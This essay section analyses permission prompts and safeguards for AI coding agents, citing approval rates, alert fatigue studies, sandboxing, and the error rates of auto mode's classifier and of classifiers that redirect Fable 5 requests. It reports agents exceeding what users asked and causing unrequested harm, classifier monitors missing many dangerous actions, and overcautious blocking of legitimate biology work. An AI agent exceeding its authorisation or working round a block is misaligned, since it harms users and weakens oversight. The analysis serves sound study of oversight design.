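Users approve nearly all permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. As with drug alerts, high approval rates alone do not show that people are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do push back on some requests. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how carefully they check for danger.

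A controlled study that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. It gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with the alert fatigue seen in hospitals, although testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users.

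Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules are broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for instance, allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Anthropic provides this mode, so it is an escape hatch rather than a bypass, but it is much wider than Rust's "unsafe" blocks, which cover only a marked piece of code and not a whole session.

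Independent studies also find that people stop reading the prompts, but these studies are small or lack a comparison group. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants reported using "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt lacked the information the user needed to judge the command. The reports don't show how many users approve everything without an incident, so we can't tell from them how much automatic approval raises the risk.

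People who switch the prompts off may still be supervising the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. Some may have stopped checking every command and started watching the work as a whole more closely.

False alarms are also hard to separate from inconvenience here, because most prompts concern a harmless command and every prompt interrupts the user. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore wrongly treat such approvals as consent and ask even less often.

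### Fewer prompts

A sandbox reduces the number of prompts by limiting what a command can do. The operating system lets the agent change files only in certain folders and connect only to approved servers. Inside those limits, the agent can work without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use.

The sandbox is a strengthened specification, since it also blocks harmless work outside its limits. Anthropic acknowledges that each new capability needs configuring and that the sandbox doesn't suit tasks requiring wider network access. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that the protection depends on setting the limits correctly. Within those limits, an agent can also do more than the user asked, as participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* had experienced.

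Prompts can also offer narrower choices. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system that limits each "Always Allow" to a specific boundary, such as one project folder. Participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they used the ordinary "Always Allow", which covers everything a tool can do. The limited permissions let them avoid repeated prompts inside the boundary while keeping the check outside it.

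### Automatic approval

Anthropic introduced auto mode for users who found sandboxes too much trouble and were switching off the prompts instead. Reading files and editing them within the project need no approval. A classifier based on a language model checks most other actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or beyond what the user requested. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

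The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, which leans towards blocking, wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. A slower model then reconsiders whatever the filter flags, which cut this error to 0.4%. But the second stage also let more dangerous actions through, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true share missed after both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

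Automatic approval thus removes most false alarms but gives up soundness. Whether it makes a user safer depends on what that user did before. Anthropic considers it a substantial improvement for people who had skipped all the checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who reviewed every command carefully. In the study with 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026, largely because of such results.

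Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions, so differences between users or tasks could explain part of the gap.

An independent test gave much worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an experiment with 128 scenarios, such as deleting old branches of code or cancelling a job, with instructions that varied in specificity. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 it should have allowed (19.8%). Some actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows certain kinds of action without checking them. Among the 160 that did, the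 classifier missed 70.3% of the actions it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed.

These figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because the tests differ. The commands in the study with 1,053 testers were clearly dangerous, whereas the independent test included vague requests that left it unclear what the user had authorised. Anthropic found the same weakness in its own 52 cases, where the classifier usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A single error rate is therefore a poor guide to how auto mode will perform on a different mix of tasks.

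### Classifiers that redirect requests

Developers can also use classifiers to restrict which requests a model answers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers to send requests about cybersecurity and most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Such classifiers are statistical and not sound. To miss fewer harmful requests, Anthropic chose to block many that were probably harmless, a policy it calls a "safety margin". It reported that the classifiers acted in fewer than 5% of sessions, but this figure includes correct decisions and is an average over all users, so it is not a false-positive rate. For a biologist, almost every relevant request went to the weaker model. Users objected most strongly to a separate restriction on AI development, which Anthropic had not made visible to them. Fortune (2026) reports that the company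 apologised, made the restriction visible and warned that false positives might increase while it refined the classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new cybersecurity classifier that closed a reported gap but flagged more harmless coding requests. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a more precise classifier cut the number of redirected biology requests by about 85% in tests. Everyday health questions now usually reach Fable 5, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so most professional biologists cannot yet use Fable 5 for their research.
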